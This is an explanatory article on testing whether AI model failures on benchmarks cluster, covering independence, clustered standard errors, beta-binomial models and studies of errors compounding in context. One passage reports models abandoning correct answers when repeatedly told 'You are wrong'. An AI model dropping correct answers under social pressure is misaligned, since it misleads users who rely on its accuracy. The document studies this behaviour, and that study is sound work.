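# Do AI model failures on benchmarks come in streaks? How to test for it

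## What does it mean for a model's failures to be independent?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside evaluators use to test an AI model, usually a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to respond to what users type). A person, a script or another model marks each answer as a pass or a failure. The main result is the share of passes, sometimes with an error bar.

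An accuracy score leaves out the order of passes and failures. A model that fails 20 items out of 200 scores 90 percent whether its failures are scattered through the test or clustered in a few stretches. The usual formula for an error bar assumes that each outcome is independent of the others, so the bar is too short when failures cluster. Claims that a model rarely fails depend even more on this assumption, because a thousand passes in a row are much weaker evidence if failures come in clusters and the test happened to miss them.

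### Items, outcomes and trials

An item is one question or task in an evaluation, scored pass or fail. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the NAAIMES network of nine countries and the European Union, notes that the number of items affects statistical power, which is the chance that a test detects a real difference.

The outcome sequence is the list of passes and failures in the order the evaluator ran the items. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, asks evaluators to record that order and where each conversation begins and ends. This is easy to do during the run, but the order can't be recovered later from a score.

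A Bernoulli trial is an event with exactly two possible outcomes and some probability for each. A coin toss is one, and so is an item that a model either passes or fails. Outcomes are independent if knowing the others does not change the probability that this item fails:

P(item *t* fails, given all the other outcomes) = P(item *t* fails)

If failures are independent, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its individual outcomes. If three items have failure probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the sequence fail, pass, fail has probability *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₂) × *p*₃. Most of what makes error bars easy to calculate comes from multiplying probabilities this way.

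Independence is, in Zhao's words, "an assumption to justify, not a property conferred by counting more tests". Zhao lists the conditions that justify it in the simplest case, safety software that responds to separate requests. Outcomes count as independent trials with the same probability of failure if the requests are independent draws from the same pattern of use, the system's configuration and the way it resets between requests stay fixed, and the grader is accurate. A language model behind a commercial service may not meet these conditions.

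*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) treats independence as reasonable if every item gets a fresh session, and doubtful if the model's context (the text it has before it when it writes) still contains earlier items and its answers to them. That seems right, but a fresh session removes only the most obvious way one answer can affect the next. Failures can still be related when two questions use the same passage, or when a fault in the provider's service affects several requests in a row.

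### Equal rates, independence and exchangeability

The abbreviation i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed", makes it easy to forget that the term combines two claims. People often assume a third without noticing, that the order of the outcomes carries no information. Each of the three claims can hold when another fails.

Failures can be independent without being equally likely. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 easy items, each with a 2 percent chance of failure, and then 100 hard ones, each with an 18 percent chance. If the outcomes are independent, then for someone who knows both rates, learning that the model failed item 150 doesn't change the probability that it will fail item 151. But about 18 of the 20 expected failures will still fall in the second half of the test, because the items there are harder.

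Whether the failure rates count as equal also depends on what one holds fixed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a huge unseen pool. Before the draw, every item has the same chance of failing, which is the average over the pool. After the draw, Miller models the score on each question as that question's own expected score plus a random part that varies from one answer to the next. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The claim that "all items have the same failure probability" may therefore be true before the questions are drawn but false for the particular questions in the test. Independence is also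 always conditional on what one already knows.

A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if every reordering has the same probability, so that the probability depends on the number of failures and not their positions. Independent trials with the same failure rate are exchangeable, but the outcomes on the 100 easy items followed by 100 hard ones are not, because failures are more likely late in the sequence.

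Outcomes can be exchangeable and still depend on one another. Suppose a provider has two versions of a model, one that fails 5 percent of items and one that fails 35 percent, and a coin toss decides which version serves an entire evaluation. The evaluator can't tell which one was chosen. Before the test starts, each item has a 20 percent chance of failing. If item 1 fails, the worse version is probably the one being tested, and the chance that item 2 fails rises to 31 percent, so the outcomes are dependent. Yet fail-pass-pass, pass-fail-pass and pass-pass-fail all have the same probability, 9.65 percent, so the order of outcomes within one evaluation can't reveal the dependence.

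The evaluator has to repeat the whole evaluation to detect this. With 100 items in each run, the failure counts would cluster around 5 and around 35. If failures were independent and had one common rate, the counts would follow a binomial distribution, and about 95 percent of them would fall between 12 and 28. Variation greater than that of the binomial distribution is called overdispersion, and it can appear between groups of items as well as between repeated runs.

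Suppose the provider occasionally switches between model versions during the evaluation. Failures cluster in the stretches handled by the worse version, so the order of outcomes carries information. This is serial dependence, in which the probability of failure changes with the outcomes or conditions just before it. An analysis that assumes independence will not detect it. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that statistical models that assume independence treat outcomes as exchangeable and use only the totals of passes and failures, so reordering the record would not change the result.

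### Chance produces clumps as well

Unfortunately the eye is a poor judge of order. Here are three sequences of 20 items, with P for a pass and F for a failure:

```
PPPFPPPPFPPPPFPPPPFP
PPFPPPPPPPFFPPPPPFPP
PPPPPPPPFFFFPPPPPPPP
```

Each string has four failures, a rate of 20 percent. If failures are independent at that rate, these exact strings are equally probable, at about 1 in 22,000 each. So the low probability of the particular string cannot explain why four failures in a row look suspicious.

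How suspicious a pattern is depends on how many orderings share it. Four failures fit into 20 places in 4,845 ways, and only 17 of those (0.35 percent) put all four side by side. But 2,465 of the orderings (51 percent) have at least two failures next to each other. If failures are independent, an evaluator who takes any `FF` as evidence of a bad spell will be wrong about more than half of such records. The evenly spaced string, which many people would pick as the "random" one, is also unusual, because only 70 orderings (1.4 percent) keep four or more passes between every failure and the next.

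Longer tests will have more adjacent failures by chance. If a model fails 10 percent of 1,000 items independently, on average there will be about ten places where one failure directly follows another, and about one where three failures occur in a row. So "streak" has to mean more than "some failures next to each other". A streak is a group of failures closer together in the sequence than we would expect if failures were independent, so we need to work out that expectation before we can identify one.

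### A constructed example with 201 outcomes

The following record is constructed. No model produced it, and the numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

An evaluator runs 201 items in order. The sequence begins and ends with a pass and contains 20 failures, so the failure rate is just under 10 percent. Between 201 outcomes there are 200 transitions, steps from one outcome to the next:

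- failure to failure: 6
- failure to pass: 14
- pass to failure: 14
- pass to pass: 166

The last outcome is a pass, so each of the 20 failures is followed by another outcome. Six of those next outcomes are failures, so the failure rate after a failure is 30 percent. Of the 181 passes, 180 are followed by another outcome, and 14 of those next outcomes are failures, so the failure rate after a pass is 7.8 percent.

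The difference between these two rates is the persistence, written ρ (the Greek letter rho):

ρ = P(failure after a failure) − P(failure after a pass) = 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.22

If outcomes are independent and share one failure probability, the true value of ρ is zero, though measurements from finite records will vary around that. ρ is positive when a failure is more likely after another failure than after a success, and negative when it is less likely.

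The failure rate alone determines almost none of this. Every sequence in the table has 201 items and 20 failures, and begins and ends with a pass. Only the arrangement differs.

| Arrangement of the same 20 failures | Failure to failure | Pass to failure | Failure rate after a failure | Failure rate after a pass | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No two adjacent | 0 | 20 | 0% | 11.1% | −0.11 |
| Equal rates after a failure and after a pass | 2 | 18 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
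| The constructed example | 6 | 14 | 30% | 7.8% | 0.22 |
| All in one block | 19 | 1 | 95% | 0.6% | 0.94 |

All four records would appear on a leaderboard as the same score, 90 percent.

The table also shows how little evidence the example contains. The gap between 30 percent and 7.8 percent comes from only four extra adjacent pairs of failures, since the example has six failure-to-failure steps and an arrangement with ρ of exactly zero has two. Splitting up one pair, by moving a single failure to a place among the passes, lowers ρ from 0.22 to 0.17. With only 20 failures, a ρ of 0.22 could reflect something about the model or just luck, and deciding which takes a proper test.

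### Patterns that can look alike

Suppose the clustering is real. It still has several possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

Failures may concentrate on certain items, because some questions are too hard for the model or trigger a particular error. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that language-model failures are systematic, with a small subset of inputs accounting for most of them. If those items are next to each other in the running order, the outcome sequence will look streaky. In the independent evaluation with 100 easy items followed by 100 hard ones, the failure rate would on average be about 16 percent after a failure and 9 percent after a pass. This gives a positive ρ even though no outcome influences any other.

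A model may also fail related items together. If it misreads a passage, it may well get several questions about that passage wrong, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, treats questions on the same passage as one cluster. Near-duplicate items have a similar effect. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) checked several popular benchmarks for groups of similar prompts and found signs of them in every one.

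Failures may also cluster in time because something about the session or the service has changed and stays changed for a while. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish this temporal dependence from dependence caused by the structure of a dataset. A streak is evidence about how the model behaves over the course of use, rather than about what the test contains, only when the dependence is temporal.

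A single outcome sequence, such as the one with 201 items, cannot distinguish between these explanations, since any of them could have produced the six adjacent pairs. Rerunning the items in a different order helps a good deal. Failures caused by particular items recur on those items in their new positions, and failures caused by a passage recur on its questions. There is no reason to expect this of failures caused by a bad spell.

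## Do clusters come from the questions rather than the model?

Clusters often come from the questions. Test writers tend to put similar questions next to each other, and similar questions tend to be about equally hard, so the order of a benchmark's questions can be enough to produce streaks.

### Sorting by difficulty

Take the evaluation in which the model fails half the items 2 percent of the time and the other half 18 percent of the time. Suppose first that the evaluator tosses a coin before each item to choose an easy or a hard one. An item the model fails was probably hard (the odds are 9 to 1), but the next toss doesn't depend on it, so the model's chance of failing the next item is still 10 percent and the persistence ρ is zero.

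Shuffling a fixed set of 100 easy and 100 hard items gives almost the same result. Each hard item that appears leaves one fewer for the rest of the sequence, which makes ρ slightly negative (−0.0004), far too small an effect for a test to detect.

If the evaluator runs all the easy items first and then all the hard ones, we get the earlier rates of about 16 and 9 percent. Apart from the single step between the two halves, the next item is always of the same kind, so the calculation is:

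```
after a failure:  (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.18) / (0.02 + 0.18) = 16.4%
after a pass:     (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.82 × 0.18) / (0.98 + 0.82) =  9.3%
```

So ρ is 0.07 only because a failure is evidence that the test has reached its hard half. If the evaluator alternates easy and hard items instead, a failure is evidence that the next item is easy. The failure rate is then 3.6 percent after a failure and 10.7 percent after a pass, so ρ is −0.07 for the same model and the same items.

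For items sorted into long blocks there is a short formula:

ρ = (variance of the items' failure rates) / (mean rate × (1 − mean rate)) = 0.0064 / 0.09 = 0.071

Difficulty could also explain the constructed record of 201 outcomes, where ρ was 0.22, if the hard questions were grouped in a small block. Two equal halves of different difficulty couldn't produce that ρ, because with a mean failure rate of 10 percent the widest possible split is 0 and 20 percent, which gives only 0.11. But if 40 hard questions in a row each failed 38 percent of the time and the other 160 or so failed 3 percent of the time, we would expect 20 failures, with a failure rate of 29.6 percent after a failure and 7.8 percent after a pass. The record has 20 failures and rates of 30 and 7.8 percent, so we can't tell from these counts whether a block of questions was hard or the model temporarily did worse.

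Running the items in random order removes this problem. For an existing record, an evaluator can instead shuffle outcomes only within groups of items of similar difficulty. This requires a difficulty estimate from outside the record, such as other models' results.

### Several questions on one passage

Items can also go together because they share material, such as a reading passage. Statisticians measure how alike the outcomes in such a group are with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the correlation between two outcomes from the same group. If items fail at an average rate *p*, it is

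ICC = (P(both items fail) − *p*²) / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

The ICC is 0 if outcomes within a group are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, and 1 if all the items in a group pass or fail together. Suppose a test has 40 passages with five questions each, a failure rate of 10 percent and an ICC of 0.25. If the model fails one question on a passage, it has a 32.5 percent chance of failing each other question on that passage. In printed order, four out of five pairs of consecutive questions share a passage, so ρ is about 0.20, nearly as high as in the 201-item record.

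If the evaluator shuffles all 200 questions, ρ falls to about 0.005, because neighbours in the sequence now rarely share a passage. A test for streaks will then miss the groups, but questions that share a passage are still not independent, so the error bar remains wrong. The test has only 40 passages, and if the draw happened to include several that the model misreads, the score will be too low.

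Miller took the remedy from the social sciences, where researchers call it the clustered standard error, and recommended it for language-model evaluations. It adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If two questions in a group both score above average or both below, their product is positive and the error bar grows. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error.

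In the 40-passage example, the ordinary squared standard error is 0.1 × 0.9 / 200 = 0.00045. The 800 ordered pairs of questions from the same passage contribute 0.25 × 0.09 each on average, and dividing their sum by 200² adds another 0.00045. This doubles the variance and raises the standard error from 2.1 to 3.0 percentage points, the same as for 100 independent questions.

On real evaluations of Anthropic models, Miller found that the size of the correction varied a lot:

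| Benchmark | What a group shares | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | one maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | a passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has 9,622 questions in 588 groups, and a ratio of three means they give about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. MGSM has ten versions of each of 250 problems, so its ICC is easy to work out and comes to about 0.28. This is probably because a model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too. The correction for RACE-H is much smaller, which suggests that sharing a passage doesn't always matter much.

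None of these figures depends on the order in which the model was given the questions, because the formula gives the same result for any reordering that keeps the group labels attached. We therefore can't tell from a ratio of three whether one wrong answer led to the next or whether the passage was hard to begin with.

The formula also needs many groups because it relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that error bars of this kind suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but fail on small, specialised ones. When questions are grouped, a benchmark's size here is its number of groups, so a test with 1,000 questions on eight documents is small.

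### Groups that nobody has labelled

Unlike a reading test, most benchmarks don't mark which questions belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Mary Llewellyn and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute infer the groups from the text of the prompts. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. An algorithm then merges the nearest prompts until a chosen number of groups remains. They assume that all prompts in a group share one success rate, and that before seeing the results, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Since nobody knows the right number of groups, they try many and average over them, giving more weight to those that better account for the results. This is a hierarchical model, in which prompts belong to groups and the groups make up the benchmark.

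Llewellyn and colleagues tried it on four sets of adversarial prompts from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses. The attacks included instructions hidden in a text and requests that lead a model to recommend JavaScript packages that don't exist. Two models with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia and Mamba, answered every prompt 25 times. The researchers then held back some prompts and predicted their results from the rest.

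Grouping reduced the average prediction error by between 4 and 73 percent. For Mamba on prompts about terminal control codes, it also improved the predictive log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a fitted statistical model gives to outcomes held back from the fitting. The score was −566 when all prompts shared one success rate, −133 or −97 with inferred groups, depending on the type of embedding, and −115 with groups labelled by hand. So results on similar prompts were a good guide to results on new ones, and a program could find the similar prompts about as well as a person. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the effective number of samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

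The correction also narrowed the gap between the two models. On the control-code prompts, the simple averages were 31 percent for Mamba and 21 percent for Pythia, and after grouping they were 26 and 24 percent. The scores changed partly because the method gives every group the same weight, however many prompts it contains. Miller's formula changes only the uncertainty. Equal weights make sense if 30 near-duplicates are an accident of how somebody built the test, but less sense if users actually send that kind of prompt 30 times as often.

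Mamba's grouped interval was narrower than its simple one (24 to 28 percent, compared with 22 to 40), although one would expect dependence to widen it. The grouped interval covers uncertainty about the success rates of the groups in this benchmark. Unlike Miller's approach, it doesn't cover the possibility that another benchmark of the same kind would have contained different groups. Both models are also very small by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger ones. The method uses the wording of the prompts but not their position, so it can't detect streaks, and all the structure it finds comes from the test.

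### The beta-binomial model

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know how overdispersed the failure counts are, not which items go together. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark as a collection of prompts, each with its own probability of success drawn from a distribution of difficulties. The beta-binomial model is a convenient version of this idea. It draws a failure rate for each group of outcomes from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean μ, then draws the number of failures in the group from a binomial distribution with that rate.

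The concentration parameter κ (the Greek letter kappa) controls how far the rates spread. If κ is very large, every group has nearly the same rate and the model becomes the ordinary binomial. If κ is small, some groups almost always fail and others almost never do. The link with the intraclass correlation is simple: ICC = 1 / (κ + 1). With an average failure rate of 10 percent, this gives:

| κ | ICC | Chance that a second item in the group fails, given one failure | Standard deviation of the failure count in groups of 100 |
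|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (binomial) | 0 | 10% | 3.0 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 10.9% | 4.2 |
| 13 | 0.07 | 16.4% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 32.5% | 15.2 |

The third row has the same ICC as the easy and hard items. The second row is perhaps more worrying, because nobody would notice the difference between 10 and 10.9 percent in a list of outcomes, yet that difference makes the count 40 percent more variable.

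A group here can be several attempts at one task. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Buran and Čadek used the model this way on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, which tests agents that use software tools. They started from the Rasch model, in which the log-odds that an agent passes a task are the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Adding κ to allow for extra variation markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The agents' rankings hardly changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty, which matters when two agents have similar scores.

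An agent's repeated attempts at a task can look correlated because the Rasch model has the wrong pass rate for that agent on that task. The model gives each agent a single ability, so an agent that is unusually good at geometry will pass geometry problems repeatedly where the model predicts mixed results. Repeated runs may also influence each other, or an agent's performance may vary over time. For example, a fault in the provider's service during one batch of runs would produce overdispersion.

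*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI analysers rediscover real software vulnerabilities, reports that adding κ to its Rasch model raised the predictive log score by 155 (standard error 21). Without κ, letting the vulnerabilities differ in how sharply they separate strong analysers from weak ones raised the score by about 45. With κ already in the model, the same change gave no improvement. Part of the gain from κ therefore probably came from making up for the Rasch model's poor description of the items. The remaining 110 or so could come from real variation between runs, or from some feature of the items that neither model describes.

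Leaving out question difficulty makes κ even harder to interpret. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which uses mixtures of beta distributions for evaluations with few trials, lists the lack of a term for shared question difficulty among its limitations. Even with such a term, the beta-binomial model treats the outcomes in a group as exchangeable, regardless of order, so κ can't distinguish a temporary drop in the AI model's performance from a lasting weakness on that group of questions. A hierarchical switching model, which combines question difficulty with a hidden state that persists over time, may be able to distinguish them.

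### Failures that keep coming back to the same prompts

Another way to test whether the items cause the clusters is to give the model the same item many times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) did this with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) and about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark that takes its risk categories from regulations and company policies.

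In the first stage, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. On average, 14.4 percent of responses failed. If every response had failed independently at that rate, 63 percent of prompt-model pairs would have had no failures in three tries. Instead, 81.7 percent had none, and several prompts failed all three times.

Pooling a weak model with three better ones explains only a little of this gap. The weakest model failed 31.9 percent of the time. If its failures were independent, 32 percent of its prompts would have no failures, but Broadwater reports roughly two-thirds. A beta-binomial model that matches the two pooled figures has a κ of about 0.26, or an ICC of about 0.8, which means that a prompt that fails once will usually fail again.

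The second stage sampled 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. Most estimates stabilized only after 20 to 50 responses, and models with similar scores on the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. Three clean responses are therefore weak evidence in a safety test, because a prompt that fails one time in 30 will usually produce them.

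Broadwater reports that the estimated failure probability rose with the number of responses before levelling off. This is puzzling because, if responses to a prompt are independent and have a fixed failure rate, the expected proportion of failures is the same after three responses as after 100. But the share of prompts with at least one failure should rise. If the failure rate itself rose, later responses were worse than earlier ones, which would be a serial effect. Comparing the first responses with the last would show whether this happened.

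The study assumes independence and doesn't test it. A longer account, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which uses about 90 prompts, calls the assumption a practical approximation. It warns that rate limits or temporary service faults could correlate the responses and make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. The order in which an evaluator runs the prompts can also create streaks. Running one prompt 100 times in a row produces a long streak if the model usually fails it, whereas going through all the prompts before repeating any spreads the same failures out.

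### Several checks on one task

In agent benchmarks, a single task can have several requirements, which form another kind of group. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. The tasks have 3,284 required checks in total, about 5.5 per task, and a model passes a task only if it passes every check.

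The researchers worked out how many tasks each model would pass if its checks failed independently, and all 15 models did better than that. This is what clustering does to an all-or-nothing score, since failures that pile up in some tasks leave more of the others clean. They also calculated the "co-failure lift", which is the probability that a second check fails once one has failed, divided by the probability under independence. Four of the models show the range:

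| Model | Tasks passed | Expected under independence | Lift, all tasks | Lift, easy tasks | Lift, middle tasks | Lift, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 10.8% | 1.49 | 2.10 | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.7% | 13.8% | 1.47 | 1.42 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.5% | 10.2% | 1.42 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.8% | 6.5% | 1.40 | 2.26 | 1.17 | 1.06 |

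Claude Opus 5 failed 37 percent of checks overall, so a lift of 1.49 means that when it failed one check, it failed a second about 55 percent of the time. This corresponds to an ICC of about 0.29.

Adjusting for difficulty affects the lift of some models more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol's lift almost disappears within the difficulty groups, so its failures cluster mainly because some tasks are hard, as in the sorted example with easy and hard items. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 still have a strong lift on the easy tasks, and 11 of the 15 models have a statistically significant lift on those tasks.

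Lai and colleagues interpret this as a chain reaction on easy tasks, where an early mistake ruins the rest, and as a gradual build-up of separate mistakes on hard ones. The numbers don't fully support this interpretation. Lift is the same whether the first check's failure led to the second's or the other way round, and a single forgotten action can fail three checks at once without any chain.

The result for hard tasks is also weaker than it looks. According to the main text, tasks are grouped by the length of the reference solution, but according to the appendix, they are grouped by the other models' results. The second seems more likely, because GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on short and long tasks are too similar to produce an overall lift of 1.42 from group lifts of 1.09, 1.00 and 1.03. But if the hard tasks are the ones on which most models fail most checks, the lift can't rise far above 1. If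 80 percent of checks fail, for example, it can't exceed 1.25, so a value near 1 is poor evidence that the failures are independent.

Both checks in each of these pairs come from the same task. The tasks come in packages of ten with a shared workspace that changes from one task to the next, so problems in task three could plausibly carry over to task four. Testing for that would require each task's pass or fail result in order, which the lift doesn't include.

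## What could make one failure lead to another?

One failure can make the next more likely only if something carries over between the two items. In a session that keeps earlier answers, the text of those answers carries over. An agent can also leave behind a wrong plan or a damaged file. Failures can bunch together in time without any carryover if they share a cause, such as a service fault that occurs while both items are running.

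### Errors that stay in the context

A language model produces text that fits what comes before it, so after a list of answers with many mistakes, another mistake may fit better than a correct answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning and tested for it with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

In one experiment, each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

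One wrong sum in a running total makes the later totals wrong too. To keep this from creating streaks, the researchers scored only whether the model updated its previous total correctly. If the model's total was 40 when it should have been 50, and the next word was worth 7, then 47 counted as correct. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

As a conversation gets longer, the model's errors also accumulate. To separate the effects of length and errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further. This is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, because the researchers chose how many errors to insert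 and the task was equally hard throughout.

Larger models handled length much better. Three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still made them worse.

Models trained to reason at length before they answer were the exception. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every answer in the history was wrong as when every answer was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on whether a task succeeds may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also point out that these models' earlier reasoning is dropped from the context, so they start each turn without it. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

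Other remedies were less convincing. Prompting Gemma 3 models to recheck the total each turn helped at first, but the extra text filled the context and accuracy then collapsed. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked well, but it would fail on any task that needs older turns.

Something similar happens inside a single long answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested 55 models on six kinds of task whose long answers have only one correct form, such as multiplying matrices or predicting the output of a Python program, and scored each small unit of the answer separately. When 15 percent of the earlier units were wrong, the next was right only about half the time, whereas answers with no errors so far usually stayed correct.

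Two tasks did not fit the pattern. Earlier errors mattered less when models predicted the output of code and more when they computed the Kronecker product, which multiplies every number in one matrix by every number in another.

Much of this association could come from some answers being harder than others. Suppose that, in the constructed example with failure rates of 2 and 18 percent, each answer consists entirely of easy units or entirely of hard ones, and units fail independently. If three of the first 20 units are wrong, the answer is almost certainly a hard one, and the next unit has a 17.6 percent chance of being wrong. If the first 20 are all right, that chance is 2.4 percent. The risk is about seven times higher in the first case, although no error has caused another.

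The scoring may also create streaks. Amit and colleagues compare each unit with the correct unit in the same position, so if a model leaves out one letter of a long sequence, everything after it is out of place and most of it counts as wrong. They also tried a looser alignment, which changed the results on certain tasks.

They therefore also ran an experiment, using only the DNA task. In this task, the model replaces each letter of a sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They took a model's own unfinished answer, changed some letters from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and had the model produce the next letter again. Introducing errors lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points on average, and removing errors raised it by 12. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten letters.

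So errors in the text do cause further errors here, but it is less clear how. The model has to keep its place in the sequence, and may do so by matching what it has written with the input. Wrong letters would then make it lose its place. This explanation can't account for the result of Sinha and colleagues, who gave the model the next word each turn.

Length also seems to matter a great deal. In the curves fitted by Amit and colleagues, the chance that the next letter is correct, given no errors so far, falls from 92 percent near the beginning to about 23 percent in the longest answers. They treat length as the lesser influence because most of the drop comes after about 67 letters, but a drop of 69 points is large. They didn't vary length at random, so something else about late positions may be responsible. A steady decline also gives a positive ρ, for the same reason that running the hard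 items last does.

Reasoning models were no more resilient than ordinary ones in this study, which seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues. The timing of the reasoning may explain the difference. A model that reasons once and then writes a long answer has its errors in context for the rest of that answer, while a model that reasons before every turn can ignore them. The comparison was also observational, so hard answers could explain the pattern in both kinds of model.

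### Asking the same question again

Sometimes a session keeps returning to one question. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and then replied "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row, without adding any information.

On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy the most, from 31.5 percent to 19.1 percent at its lowest point. The same prompt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.0 to 29.1 percent. "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy by about five points. As a control, the researchers repeated 500 questions to Gemini without any challenge, and its accuracy changed by less than three points.

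He and colleagues described these changes with a Markov chain, a model in which the next outcome depends only on the present one. It needs two probabilities: *a*, that a right answer turns wrong at the next turn, and *b*, that a wrong answer turns right. If a share *A* of the answers are right at one turn, the share at the next turn is

*A*(next) = *A* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *A*) × *b*

As this step repeats, accuracy approaches *b* / (*a* + *b*), whatever the starting point. The researchers estimated the two probabilities from 80 percent of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. For "Think again" on MathQA, the prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 points for Gemini.

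The constructed record of 201 outcomes has *a* = 0.078 and *b* = 0.70, which gives a long-run accuracy of 90 percent, the same as its score. Its persistence is 1 − *a* − *b* = 0.22, so failures can cluster while accuracy stays constant. In the conversations with repeated challenges, accuracy usually started above its long-run level and fell towards it.

Predicting the average is a fairly weak test of a Markov chain. Suppose a model always gets some questions right, always gets others wrong, and switches between right and wrong on a few. The average could follow much the same curve, even though the chain would be wrong about most individual questions. A stronger test would take all the questions the model gets wrong on one turn and check whether it is more likely to correct those it got right on the turn before.

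The long-run figures also call for caution. Under "Are you sure?", the chain puts Gemini's long-run accuracy on MathQA at 25.8 percent, but its observed accuracy never fell below 36.4 percent over the ten turns.

Repeated questioning doesn't always lower accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose roughly two points from about 10 percent. He et al. suggest that the model was switching between answers at random, which raises accuracy if the model starts out worse than guessing.

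These models are now old, and work from 2026 on newer ones has mostly put failed attempts into the context instead of challenging the answer. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports tests of 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, including mathematics, science and code. With a failed attempt in the context, the models did worse, and their new solutions resembled the failed one. Frontier models also did worse, but by less. Labelling the attempt as incorrect didn't solve the problem. GPT-OSS-20B, which was badly affected, got worse as it kept revising its own work.

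*Pigeonholing* (2026) inserted randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions into the conversation. All seven open-weight models became more likely to repeat the mistakes as the number of mistakes grew. Because the wrong answers were chosen at random, the repeated mistakes included ones the models were unlikely to make unprompted.

Reasoning before answering therefore does not always prevent one failure from leading to another. The thinking models in the running-total experiment had little need to use their old answers, while a model that retries a problem can easily start from its failed draft. Asking each question once in a fresh session avoids this effect, but an agent that retries after an error is still exposed to it.

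### Errors in long agent runs

An agent may take hundreds of steps, each of which depends on what it did earlier, so an early error could cause later ones. Most of the evidence that this happens is observational. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) separate studies that support a causal claim from those that only report an association. They regard the work of Sinha and colleagues, who injected errors, as the closest to an intervention.

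They also accept one natural experiment, which compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task in Toolathlon. When an agent departed from the usual sequence of tool calls, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. That increase is about the same size as ρ in the constructed record. Differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain it, because the runs compared are of the same task. But an unusual call is not necessarily a failure, and an agent that has departed from the usual sequence may need another unusual call to return to it.

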